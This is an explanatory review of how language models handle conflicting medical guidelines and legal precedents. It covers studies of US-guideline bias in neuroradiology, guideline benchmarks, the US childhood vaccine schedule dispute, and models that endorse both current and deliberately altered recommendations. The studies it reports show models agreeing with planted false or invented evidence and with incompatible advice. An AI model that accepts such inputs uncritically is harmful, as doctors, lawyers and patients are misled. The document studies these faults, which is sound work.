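# How reliable language models are in medicine and law when guidelines or precedents conflict

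## Why guidelines and precedents conflict, and what a language model does with them

Doctors can consult clinical guidelines, which are treatment or testing recommendations published by medical societies and health agencies. Lawyers rely on statutes and on precedents, the earlier court decisions that later courts must or may follow. But medical societies sometimes give opposite advice about the same drug, and courts sometimes overrule their own earlier decisions or disagree with courts elsewhere. A source conflict occurs when two authoritative sources give incompatible answers to the same question.

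Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer medical and legal questions for professionals and the public. A model writes one fluent answer whether or not its sources agree. If the answer follows one of two conflicting sources without mentioning the other, the model has made a silent choice. With disclosure, the answer states that the sources disagree, names them and gives the position of each. Disclosure isn't always right, because some conflicts have been settled. A lawyer who presents a discarded precedent as one side of an open debate also misinforms the client. Judging an answer therefore takes some knowledge of where the conflict came from and whether anything settles it.

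### How guidelines come to disagree

The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), which a US committee wrote at the request of Congress, is a standard account of how to make a guideline. A panel of clinicians, methodologists and patients first declares its members' financial and other interests. The panel works from a systematic review, which is a structured search for the studies on a question and an appraisal of their findings. For every recommendation, it weighs benefits against harms and publishes separate ratings for its confidence in the evidence and the strength of the recommendation. Outside experts and the public comment on a draft, and the panel sets a date for revision.

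The two ratings are separate because moving from evidence to advice takes judgment. A panel with good evidence that a drug prevents a few heart attacks must still decide how many side effects are worth accepting in return. The committee wanted panels to explain what part values, opinion and clinical experience had played. It also listed known faults of the field, including the failure to reconcile conflicting guidelines and the usual lack of evidence on patients with several diseases.

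Conflicts arise in four main ways. The most obvious is that different bodies issue guidance on the same subject, each with its own specialty's dangers in mind. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) compared twelve Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs that doctors also use to protect the heart and kidneys. Cardiologists' main reason to suspend the drug was symptomatic low blood pressure, while endocrinologists worried more about ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

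Guidelines also differ between countries. Chapman, Breslin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk between International Cardiovascular Disease Primary Prevention*, examined which patients qualify for treatment to prevent heart disease under the Australian, English and US guidelines, and noted that the recommendations vary despite relying on similar evidence. England's NICE and Germany's IQWiG, which both assess treatments, drew different conclusions from the same trials on chronic fatigue syndrome. *ARCagent* (2026) uses their dispute as a test case.

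Updates also create conflicts, because the old version of a society's advice stays in circulation after a revision and other societies may take years to catch up. Xie and Du found one rule to continue an SGLT2 inhibitor in patients on dialysis and another to stop it. They think the contradiction reflects different guideline versions or different readings of the evidence.

The remaining cause is that guidelines typically cover one disease, while many patients have multimorbidity, meaning two or more long-term diseases at once, so rules can conflict even when experts don't disagree. In Xie and Du's collection, one rule recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor for patients with diabetes and moderately to severely reduced kidney function, and another rules it out for anyone with symptomatic low blood pressure. Each rule is reasonable alone, but some patients fall under both. Xie and Du counted 2,442 pairs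 of rules that conflict for only some of the patients they cover, and 37 pairs that give contrary instructions for exactly the same patients. These are counts of rules, and a single contraindication can conflict with many recommendations, so the ratio is a poor guide to how often a doctor meets each kind of conflict.

How common conflict is overall depends heavily on how it is defined. *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care* (Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 guidelines from 15 organisations. The reviewers extracted 581 recommendations, grouped those that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters, and compared their content, direction, level of evidence and strength. They rated only 44 clusters (35%) consistent, which is the figure Xie and Du cite. Of the 80 inconsistent clusters, 57 showed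 only low inconsistency and 11 (9% of all clusters) fell into the highest category.

One sharp disagreement was over statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, for people aged 75 and over. One guideline panel suggested considering them for people without diabetes whose ten-year risk was 7.5% or more, while another found too little evidence to judge. But the "low" category also contains differences that matter to a patient, such as whether to start blood-pressure drugs at a systolic reading of 130 or 140. 65% is probably too high an estimate of source conflict in the strict sense, and 9% is probably too low.

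### Precedent and the rules that rank it

Precedents in law also conflict, and law has older tools for dealing with this. In common-law systems such as those of England and the United States, the doctrine of *stare decisis* requires courts to follow earlier rulings, whereas in Italy old judgments serve only as suggestions, as Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) point out in *XAI-LAW*. Under *stare decisis*, which rulings bind a court depends on the court hierarchy. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) translates these rules into formal logic, using the civil courts of England and Wales as its example. The Supreme Court sits at the top, followed by the Court of Appeal, the High Court and the county courts, and higher courts bind lower ones. The Court of Appeal must also follow its own past decisions, the Supreme Court formally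 need not, and county court decisions bind no court.

A court overrules an earlier decision when it declares that courts should no longer follow it. A higher court can overrule a lower court's decision, and a court can overrule its own decision if its precedents don't bind it. The text of the overruled opinion stays unchanged in the law reports, so a reader can learn of the overruling only from a later document. Lawyers therefore look cases up in a citator, a database that shows whether later decisions have overruled, limited or followed a case.

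Three ranking rules settle many of the conflicts that remain. First, higher authority prevails over lower authority. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* that, under the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, federal law takes precedence over conflicting state law. Second, a later ruling prevails over an earlier one if the later court had the power to depart from it. Di Florio and colleagues combine these first two rules into one principle for precedents, under which the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. Third, a specific rule prevails over a general one, so a statute on lorry drivers' hours governs lorry drivers even where a general statute on working time conflicts with it.

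These rules can conflict with each other, as when the general statute is newer than the specific one. Specificity also doesn't help when two rules overlap and neither contains the other, as with the kidney patient who has low blood pressure. A canon, or conventional rule of interpretation, that He and colleagues describe covers one extreme case: if two truly contradictory provisions become law at the same time, neither has effect.

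The largest gap is between courts of equal rank, because they don't have to follow each other's decisions. Most US federal appeals courts cover a region, called a circuit. A decision by one of them binds the federal trial courts in its circuit but not the other appeals courts. When two appeals courts read the same federal law differently, the disagreement, called a circuit split, can last until the Supreme Court takes up the question or Congress changes the law. Until then, the right answer depends on where the client is. A federal trial court must follow its own circuit's ruling if there is one. Otherwise it can consider both of the conflicting decisions but doesn't have to follow either.

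Medicine has no equivalent of the court hierarchy. Guideline panels instead grade the evidence for each recommendation, usually placing more confidence in consistent results from large randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, than in observational studies or expert opinion. These grades don't rank the societies that issue the guidelines. When cardiologists and kidney specialists disagree, no general rule places one above the other, and both may be citing the same highly graded trials. A new edition replaces only the same society's earlier one, so a new American guideline doesn't automatically override an older European one.

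### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model can draw on two sources of information. The first is its parameters, the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts to predict text, which end up encoding a great deal of factual knowledge. Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or memory, and it does not change after training ends. The second is the prompt, which contains the user's question and any accompanying documents.

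In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents and places them in the prompt before the model answers. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used a typical setup. A search engine returned up to ten web pages for each question. A second program cut the pages into overlapping passages of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), scored each passage against the question and kept the best one from each page. The passages went into the prompt with their titles, web addresses and, where available, dates, and the model answered from them. According to *ConflictRAG* (2026), a conventional system joins all the documents together and may produce an inconsistent response without flagging the conflict.

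Retrieving the right documents doesn't eliminate conflict. In *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) describe three kinds. Two documents in the prompt can contradict each other. A document can contradict what the model learned in training, which is bound to happen with retrieval because supplying a new guideline doesn't change the model's parameters. What the model learned can also be contradictory, for instance because the training text included both the old guideline and the new one. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) links contradictory training data to uncertainty and instability, and Xu and colleagues describe the effect on users, who get different answers when they reword the same question.

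When a single document contradicts what a language model learned in training, the model usually follows the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models 450 trivia questions, each preceded by a sentence asserting a false answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models first committed to their own answers, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models accepted false answers less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

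*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) found much the same result in medicine, where the stakes are higher than with film directors. The study took 203 clinical questions and reports of the randomised trials that answer them, then replaced the treatment in both with an invented word, a mismatched drug, an object such as a bowling ball, or a poison. The nine models tested mostly answered confidently and without caveats, as if the trials were sound. A prompt urging scepticism helped only a little. Even with it, every model gave "uncertain" answers less than 13 percentage points more often, on average, than it did for the original treatments. The nine included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better. A model that accepts evidence this way will follow whichever guideline retrieval finds, even one that has been withdrawn.

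A model's answer is harder to predict when the prompt contains several documents. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models readily accepted coherent outside evidence that contradicted their memory, but favoured evidence that matched their memory when the prompt contained both. *Tug-of-War between Knowledge* (2024) reports the same bias, plus a tendency to favour the claim that appears most often. Both studies are old by the standards of the field. If these tendencies persist, they are a problem for legal work, where decades of opinions may cite a precedent that one recent decision has overruled, and a model that favours the most frequent claim would tend to follow the overruled precedent.

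### Noticing, resolving and disclosing

Cattan and colleagues argue that the right response depends on why the sources differ. If one is out of date, the answer should follow the newer one and may mention the older one. If opinion or research is divided, the answer should set out the positions neutrally. If the sources are compatible but address different aspects of the question, the answer should combine them without presenting them as conflicting.

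When medical guidelines or legal precedents conflict, a language model has to notice the conflict, resolve it if a rule settles it, and disclose it if no rule does. For example, a dialysis patient might ask whether to stay on an SGLT2 inhibitor when one guideline panel advises continuing and another advises stopping. If the two guidelines are successive editions from one society, the model should follow the newer one. If they are current guidelines from two societies, it should name both and state what each panel advises.

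In law, a question about the federal constitutional right to abortion brings up *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). *Dobbs* overruled *Roe*, so an answer that treats them as competing authorities is wrong. An answer should present both sides when a circuit split is unresolved and the client's own circuit hasn't ruled.

A model can be competent at one of these tasks and poor at another. Cattan and colleagues tested this on 458 search queries that human annotators had labelled with the type of conflict, if any. A language model judged whether each response took the right form, and it agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its "thinking" mode, responded appropriately to 74.2% of the questions with outdated or false sources, but to only 36.2% of those where opinion or research was divided. On the divided questions,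 it typically failed by presenting one viewpoint without acknowledging the others, or by presenting several but strongly favouring one.

When the researchers put the correct conflict type in the prompt, the same model's score on divided questions rose to 87.9%. It still reached 73.3% when it had to identify the type itself as a separate first step. So the model could write a balanced answer fairly well once the type of conflict had been identified, and much of its difficulty was in recognising that a question called for one.

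Newer models recognise the type of conflict somewhat more often. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, reran the classification test on 406 of the queries, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the right type for 70.0% of them, against 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tried eleven fast, cheap classifiers and found that publication dates played no measurable role in the results, which is a concern for fields where the date may decide which source still holds.

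These were general web queries, and the categories don't fit law perfectly. An overruled case would count as outdated information, which is roughly right. But a circuit split would count as divided opinion, even for a client whose own circuit has already given a binding answer.

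## Brain-imaging guidelines that differ between countries

The right guideline can depend on the country where a doctor works, just as the right precedent can depend on the circuit where a client lives. *Cultural bias in large language models’ ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines* (Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can follow the guideline that applies. Neuroradiologists use scans to diagnose problems of the brain and spine, and their professional societies disagree about some fairly ordinary cases.

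### Thirty cases with two authoritative answers

Two neuroradiologists at Lille University Hospital in France searched hospital cases for situations where a US society and a non-US society had published conflicting recommendations. They counted a conflict if the guidelines differed on whether to scan, which type of scan to use, how soon to do it, or how to set up the machine. They found 30 guidelines from 18 American, Canadian, British, French and European societies. The team then wrote 30 short fictional patient cases, called vignettes, in which a US recommendation conflicted with one from elsewhere.

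The paper uses acute stroke to explain why such differences matter. A stroke can come from a blocked artery or from bleeding, and the drugs that dissolve a clot make bleeding worse. US protocols therefore start with CT, a quick X-ray scan that can rule out bleeding before doctors give clot-dissolving drugs. French and Korean hospitals put more emphasis on early MRI, which helps doctors work out what caused the stroke and how well the patient is likely to recover.

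A doctor might describe a patient with sudden weakness down one side and ask a model which scan to order. The answer would be CT in the United States and MRI in France, and both are defensible. But a French stroke unit may have organised its staff and treatment times around MRI, so advice to order a CT could disrupt the patient's care. The advice could also matter in court, because French courts judge malpractice by what a reasonable clinician working in France would have done.

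The team tested three general-purpose models on the vignettes in March and April 2025: OpenAI's o3 (GPT-o3 in the paper), Mistral Large from the French company Mistral AI, and DeepSeek R1 from China. In the *implicit* condition, the prompt gave the case without mentioning any guideline or country. The team repeated these prompts a day later and also ran them in French.

In the *explicit* condition, the prompt ended with the question "Which imaging should I perform?" and an instruction to answer using a named guideline, such as the New Orleans Head CT Criteria, a US rule on when to scan after a minor head injury. Each vignette appeared twice in this condition, once with the US guideline and once with the competing guideline, for a total of 60 prompts per model.

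The two neuroradiologists who had chosen the cases also scored the answers, working separately. They checked whether each answer matched the guideline in question, and counted an answer that suggested a wrong or non-existent examination as following neither guideline. They agreed on 93% of ratings and settled the rest by discussion. They didn't score whether an answer mentioned that the guidelines conflict, so one that chose CT and added that French hospitals prefer MRI would presumably have counted the same as one that just chose CT.

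### What the models answered

When the prompt named no guideline, all three models gave the American answer in 27 of 30 cases. Switching to French made little difference. Every figure in the table is a number of answers out of 30.

| Condition | GPT-o3 | Mistral Large | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guideline named, English: followed the US one | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| No guideline named, French: followed the US one | 26 | 24 | 25 |
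| US guideline named: followed it | 23 | 24 | 26 |
| Non-US guideline named: followed it | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Non-US guideline named, web search on: followed it | 24 | 19 | 15 |
| Non-US guideline named, full text attached: followed it | 27 | 24 | 26 |

The most quotable result, 27 out of 30, is weak evidence of a fault. A doctor who writes in English and doesn't mention a country might well be American, so following current US guidance in that situation isn't a mistake. It would be better to ask where the doctor works or say that the guidelines disagree, but the study didn't score answers on that.

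The French prompts are slightly more informative, since few American doctors consult a chatbot in French. But in many of the pairs the alternative wasn't a French guideline, and a question in French gives no particular reason to prefer a British recommendation to an American one.

The explicit condition is much stronger evidence because the prompt names the guideline, which determines the right answer. The models followed US guidelines 77% to 87% of the time and non-US guidelines 30% to 37% of the time. Bazerbachi and colleagues report that the three models rarely suggested wrong or invented examinations, so in most of the failures on non-US guidelines they presumably gave the American recommendation. This is worse than a silent choice between guidelines, because a doctor who asks for the French guideline's advice and gets the American society's advice has no reason to suspect a switch.

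Naming the guideline helped the models only slightly. The two guidelines in each pair contradict each other, so a model that ignored the name and gave the same default answer for both would score at most 30 out of 60. The three models scored 33, 34 and 35. Naming the non-US guideline raised the number of answers that matched it from at most 3 to between 9 and 11. But naming the US guideline produced slightly fewer answers that matched it than naming no guideline. That drop could easily be chance, though it would be surprising if the models reliably recalled each guideline by its title.

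Thirty vignettes are too few to rank the models, but enough to show the gap between their results on US and non-US guidelines. For DeepSeek R1, the 95% confidence interval runs from 17% to 48% on non-US guidelines and from 70% to 95% on US ones. GPT-o3 had the narrowest gap of the three models, and even that gap was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

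The 90% figure also doesn't measure how often a doctor would get unsuitable advice in practice, because the researchers deliberately picked cases where the guidelines conflict. They expect smaller effects in specialties whose international standards are more uniform. They measured agreement with guidelines rather than benefit to patients. They mention preliminary evidence from the Penda Health study in Kenya that support from a language model reduced diagnostic errors even when its advice didn't strictly follow local guidelines.

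The team later tested MedGemma 1.5, a medical model Google released in January 2026, on the hospital's own hardware, and it did worse. When no guideline was named, it gave the American answer in 19 of 30 English cases and the non-US answer in none. The other 11 answers matched neither. When a non-US guideline was named, it followed that guideline in one of 30 attempts in English and five in French, compared with 15 and 16 when a US guideline was named.

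Medical training may not be the cause of this. MedGemma 1.5 has 4 billion parameters and DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion, so the study cannot separate the effect of specialisation from the effect of size.

### Supplying the guideline itself

To improve scores in the explicit condition, the researchers either turned on web search or attached the complete guideline as a PDF. Web search raised GPT-o3's score on non-US guidelines from 11 to 24 and Mistral Large's from 9 to 19. DeepSeek R1's score rose from 9 to 15, which the researchers didn't count as an improvement.

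Attaching the PDF worked better for all three models. Across US and non-US guidelines combined, GPT-o3 reached 95.0% accuracy, DeepSeek R1 90.0% and Mistral Large 86.7%. The paper's abstract reports accuracies above 90% for all models, but the detailed results support that only for GPT-o3. Each model still gave two to four fewer correct answers for the non-US guidelines than for the US ones, and 30 vignettes are too few to establish whether that remaining gap is real.

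The size of the improvement is less certain because the researchers ran the original prompts through the companies' programming interfaces but tested the remedies on the public chat websites, to imitate how a doctor would use them. The websites may add hidden instructions or settings, which could explain some of the gain. They are unlikely to explain most of it, since DeepSeek R1 went from 9 to 26 with the PDF but only to 15 with web search on the same website.

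Some errors remained even with the right document in the prompt. Bazerbachi and colleagues suggest that the websites may have extracted the PDF text badly, or that the models may have had trouble finding one relevant passage in a long document.

The larger limitation is that someone has to choose which guideline to attach. In the experiment, the researchers knew which one applied and attached only that one. Models readily accepted the treatments that Mo and colleagues invented, so they would probably follow the wrong country's guideline just as readily. The Lille team thinks safe use may require systems specific to a country or hospital, with the national guidelines built in as a separate layer. The hospital would then choose the guideline instead of the model, and someone there could be responsible for keeping it current.

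### Knowing a recommendation and knowing whose it is

Bazerbachi and colleagues describe their result as a bias towards US guidelines. A model could produce this result because it has learned both recommendations but gives the American one more often, or because it hasn't learned the foreign guideline well enough to reproduce it on request. The models had little difficulty following a non-US guideline once they were given its text as a PDF, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for much of the gap in the explicit condition.

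Both explanations lead back to training data. Three companies on three continents built the main models, yet the results were almost identical, so a deliberate choice by any one developer is an unlikely cause. The Lille team points to text that all three models were probably trained on. Developers keep their training data confidential, but the team cites a figure of 93% English text for an earlier GPT model. It also cites an analysis of 77 lung cancer guidelines in which US research accounted for 30.6% of citations. No other country reached 15%, even in its own national guidelines. The team suspects that human raters who score answers during training add to the imbalance by applying American norms. These explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them.

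A much larger study helps narrow down what the models lack. For *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines published between 2015 and August 2025. Canada, the UK and Germany each contributed around a fifth of the recommendations, and the United States only 13.3%. The researchers used a language model to write a conversation between a doctor and a patient, or a similar exchange, around each recommendation. They call the resulting test CPGBench, after "clinical practice guidelines".

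CPGBench measures three things. For *content detection*, a model reads a conversation in which someone applies the recommendation, and has to identify it. For *title grounding*, it has to name the guideline that the recommendation comes from. For *adherence*, the researchers remove the model answer from the conversation, and the model under test has to continue it in line with the recommendation. A model grader did the scoring, and 56 clinicians checked samples of its work. Their agreement with it was substantial, with a kappa between 0.62 and 0.84 depending on the task. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.)

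The eight models detected 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%. Four of them illustrate the range:

| Model | Content detection | Title grounding | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing a guideline and applying it. Part of the difference is surely that recognising advice already on the page is easier than producing it unprompted. Conflicts between guidelines may explain another part. Each conversation has one target recommendation, so a model that gives another country's equally valid advice could lose the point, particularly if the conversation leaves the country unclear. The adherence figures are therefore best read as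 how often models gave this particular guideline's advice, and they don't show that the other answers were bad medicine.

The low scores for naming guidelines matter more when sources conflict. DeepSeek R1, which was tested in both studies, recognised nearly 90% of recommendations in CPGBench, and its detection rate varied little between countries and organisations (the published variance implies a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points). Its training data therefore apparently included plenty of non-US guidance, but it named the right guideline only 13.2% of the time.

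A model with that profile would have the same difficulty DeepSeek R1 had in Lille, where the prompt gave a guideline's name and the model had to recall the contents. The comparison is imperfect because radiology makes up only 0.9% of the CPGBench recommendations, but it suggests that these models had learned a good deal of guideline content without reliably learning which organization issued it. A model that can't match recommendations to the societies that issued them can't tell a doctor that the French and American societies disagree.

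Newer models probably do better. The three main models in the Lille study are all more than a year and a half old, and the newest in CPGBench dates from August 2025. In CPGBench, GPT-5 named the right guideline almost four times as often as GPT-4o and followed 63.2% of recommendations, compared with GPT-4o's 41.8%. If that trend has continued, a current model would do better than the 30% to 37% in the Lille study. But even GPT-5 failed to name the source of seven in ten recommendations, so the problem probably remains.

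### US vaccine advice

Authorities within one country can also conflict, and telling the model the doctor's location won't settle those conflicts. A recent example is childhood vaccination in the United States. In January 2026, on an order from President Trump, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, overhauled its vaccine schedule for children. According to *Implications of year 1 Trump Administration policies for Americans’ lung health*, the CDC now recommends vaccines against RSV, a common respiratory virus, only for high-risk children. It leaves flu and COVID-19 vaccines to "shared clinical decision making", meaning families and doctors decide case by case.

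The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents about 67,000 paediatricians, has its own vaccine schedule, and many doctors have switched to it. Newser's *Pediatricians Break With CDC on Vaccine Schedule* cites a count by the health policy group KFF of 27 states, plus Washington, DC, that won't fully adopt the federal schedule. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians feel they can no longer send families to the CDC for trustworthy information, and that some are writing their own.

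A model that answers a parent's question from only one of the two schedules has chosen between them without telling the parent. One government chatbot makes that choice by design. The White House launched America.gov on September 29, 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". A system limited to those sources can draw on the CDC's position, but not the academy's unless a government page describes it.

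A chatbot that relies on official pages also inherits any change to them. Techdirt's *Clown Show* (2025) describes how the CDC rewrote its website in November 2025 to suggest, contrary to the scientific consensus, that vaccines may cause autism. If the chatbot followed its sources perfectly, it would repeat that claim.

In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, Gounder asked the chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health topics for CBS News. It got some right and some wrong. This was one doctor's test in the chatbot's first days. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted some of Trump's false claims, including that he won the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. Its operator could change its health answers just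 as quickly, so reports of any test should include the test date.

General-purpose chatbots draw on a wider range of text. In *RFK Jr.'s embrace of AI confounds some MAHA allies and medical experts* (Perrone, 2026), the bioethicist Zeke Emanuel argues that AI delivers medical expertise because it aggregates the medical literature, whatever Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. would like it to say. That may well be true for heavily researched questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism. It's less certain for the vaccine schedule itself, because CDC pages are a standard reference for American doctors and presumably appear throughout the training text, and a model that searches the web may find the new federal schedule first.

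No published study seems to have measured which side chatbots take in this dispute, or how often they disclose that it exists. The closest is *Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models*, which compares how accurate different models are about vaccines. Scoring accuracy requires agreed correct answers, and American authorities no longer agree on parts of the childhood vaccine schedule. A study of the dispute would instead have to check whether an answer names both the CDC and the academy and correctly states what each recommends.

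## Models that endorse both the current and the outdated recommendation

When a medical society revises its own advice, the new version is the one to follow, unlike in the dispute between the CDC and the paediatricians, which has no such answer. But doctors often ask a model to confirm a plan, such as starting a drug at a certain blood-sugar level, and a model that tends to agree may say yes whether the plan follows the old advice or the new. A doctor who learned the old rule may then be told it is still right. Lawyers run the same risk when they ask about overruled cases.

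Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how often models endorse both the current and the outdated recommendation in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*. The team, based mainly at Dartmouth College, built a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) called DriftMedQA, which they renamed ConflictMedQA in the November 2025 version of the paper.

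### 195 pairs of recommendations

The team took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025. For each, they wrote an altered version meant to be incompatible with the original and to stand in for outdated advice. There were five kinds of alteration.

| What changes | Share of pairs | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical context: who the advice applies to | 10% | adults under 60 → adults under 70 |
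| Diagnostic threshold | 22% | HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of 6.5% → 7.0% |
| Implementation: how care is delivered or monitored | 16% | lifelong monitoring → short-term surveillance |
| Intensity: how strongly the guideline recommends something | 27% | "may consider" → "should recommend" |
| Treatment | 25% | metformin → a GLP-1 drug |

The language model Qwen2.5-72B then turned each of the 390 recommendations into 11 short clinical scenarios. One was neutral, and the other ten included something that might sway a doctor's judgement, such as a patient's self-diagnosis, a preference for the status quo or the patient's income. This produced 4,290 scenarios, half with current advice and half with altered advice. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario. Each scenario contained only one version, so the models never had to choose between the current and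 altered advice.

Wu and colleagues calculated four measures from the answers:

- The endorsement score is the share of the 2,145 scenarios with current advice in which the model endorsed it.
- The rejection score is the share of the 2,145 scenarios with altered advice in which the model rejected it.
- The overall score is the average of the endorsement and rejection scores.
- The internal knowledge conflict ratio is the number of pairs in which the model endorsed both versions, divided by the number in which it endorsed at least one.

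### What the overall score leaves out

GPT-4o had the best overall score, 0.65. It endorsed 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of the altered ones.

GPT-4o, the model with the best overall score, endorsed 90% of the current versions and 60.5% of the altered ones (it rejected the other 39.5%). Every pair appears in both forms, so the two percentages refer to the same pairs. Even if GPT-4o endorsed the altered version in all of the 10% of pairs where it rejected the current one, it still endorsed both versions in 50.5% of pairs (60.5 minus 10). The overlap can't exceed 60.5%, the share of altered versions it endorsed. GPT-4o therefore agreed with two incompatible recommendations in between 50.5% and 60.5% of pairs.

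The conflict ratio can be higher than the overlap because it leaves out pairs in which the model rejected both versions. If the overlap was 50.5%, GPT-4o endorsed at least one version of every pair, and its conflict ratio was 0.505. If the overlap was 60.5%, it did so for 90% of pairs, and the ratio was 0.605/0.90, or 0.67. These limits assume that the team compared the two versions of a pair under the same social or cognitive factor, which seems the natural reading of their formula.

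The overall score doesn't show any of this. A model that endorsed 65% of the current recommendations and rejected 65% of the altered ones would also score 0.65, and it might never endorse both versions of a pair. A model that endorsed everything would score 0.50. Qwen2.5-72B came close to endorsing everything, accepting 92% of the current versions and 72.2% of the altered ones. It must therefore have endorsed both versions in at least 64% of pairs, yet its overall score of 0.60 was the third best.

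The conflict ratio can mislead in the opposite direction. Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral AI, had the lowest ratio (0.34) and rejected 80% of the altered advice, more than any other model. But its overall score was at most 0.60, the score of the third-best model, so it endorsed at most about 40% of the current recommendations. Its ratio was low largely because it rejected most recommendations of both kinds. Random guessing would do about as well, with a ratio of 0.33, because it would endorse both versions a quarter of the time and at least one version three-quarters of the time.

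Wu and colleagues report that larger models didn't consistently have lower conflict ratios, and that the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 7-billion version on most kinds of change. Some of this may reflect each model's tendency to answer yes rather than its medical knowledge. The average ratio across the models was highest for changes in implementation (0.55) and treatment (0.53). The treatment figure is more worrying, because a doctor may prescribe the wrong drug if a model endorses it.

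### Retrieval and preference training

One remedy is to give the model the current guideline. Wu and colleagues built a retrieval system whose library held only the 195 current recommendations. The system added the two closest matches to each prompt, and the right recommendation was among them 92% of the time. Retrieval is harder in practice because a hospital's document store may also contain old editions and other societies' guidelines.

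All the models given retrieval endorsed more of the current advice, but two of the smaller ones also endorsed more of the altered advice. Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio rose from 0.45 to 0.70 and Ministral-8B's from 0.34 to 0.40. The researchers suspect that retrieved text can encourage a model to agree when the detail that invalidates the advice doesn't stand out. An altered recommendation may differ from the real one by a single number, so a passage on the same drug and disease can look like support for it. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

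The team also tried training the models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. DPO adjusts the model's parameters to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was before training. Here the preferred answer endorsed the current version of a recommendation, and the rejected answer endorsed the altered one.

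Training continued until each model could tell the current version from the altered one in all 195 pairs. On the scenarios, however, preference training alone lowered Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio only from 0.45 to 0.43. The model had memorised which version was right, but it still endorsed both nearly as often as before when the advice appeared in a patient's story. Combining retrieval with preference training worked much better, lowering the ratio to 0.26 for Llama-3-8B and 0.10 for Ministral-8B. The combination also gave the highest overall scores, so the models weren't just rejecting more of everything.

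This is encouraging, but the scenarios were built from the same 195 recommendations that the models had memorised, so the result is weak evidence of how a trained model would handle next year's guidelines. A developer would presumably have to repeat the training after each revision. The team tested preference training on only three small models, partly because companies such as OpenAI don't release their models' parameters.

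Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on whether training carries over to new cases. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, they started from current US cancer guidelines and looked for recommendations that a small model, Qwen3-4B, wrongly rejected. They asked the model what it would recommend instead, then trained it on questions that contrasted its answer with the current recommendation. This was ordinary supervised training rather than DPO, but like DPO it used both the wrong answer and the right one.

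Huang and colleagues tested whether a model could work out how far a cancer had spread in 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry. Training with the best question format raised accuracy from 57.6% to 64.8%. Retrieval raised it only to 59.6%, and lowered the model's score on a separate test of realistic clinical conversations from 0.247 to 0.177. Two methods that edit individual facts inside a model lowered that score further, to 0.10 or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 67.3% on the cancer cases with no special training, so a hospital might gain as much by switching to a better model. Huang and colleagues didn't measure whether training stopped the model from endorsing both versions of a recommendation.

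### Advice that no society had issued

The main weakness of the Dartmouth benchmark is that the researchers made up its "outdated" advice, so a model that endorsed it wasn't recalling an old guideline. The benchmark comes closer to measuring whether a model will accept plausible advice with a wrong detail in it. That's a real fault, and it fits with the readiness to accept invented treatments that Mo and colleagues found, but it's different from failing to notice that a guideline has been withdrawn.

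Real superseded advice could be harder for a model to reject, because years of textbooks and articles repeat it, or easier, because the training text may include articles that announce and explain the change. In a separate study, *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes built two sets of medical questions, one limited to topics where the consensus had changed, and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge.

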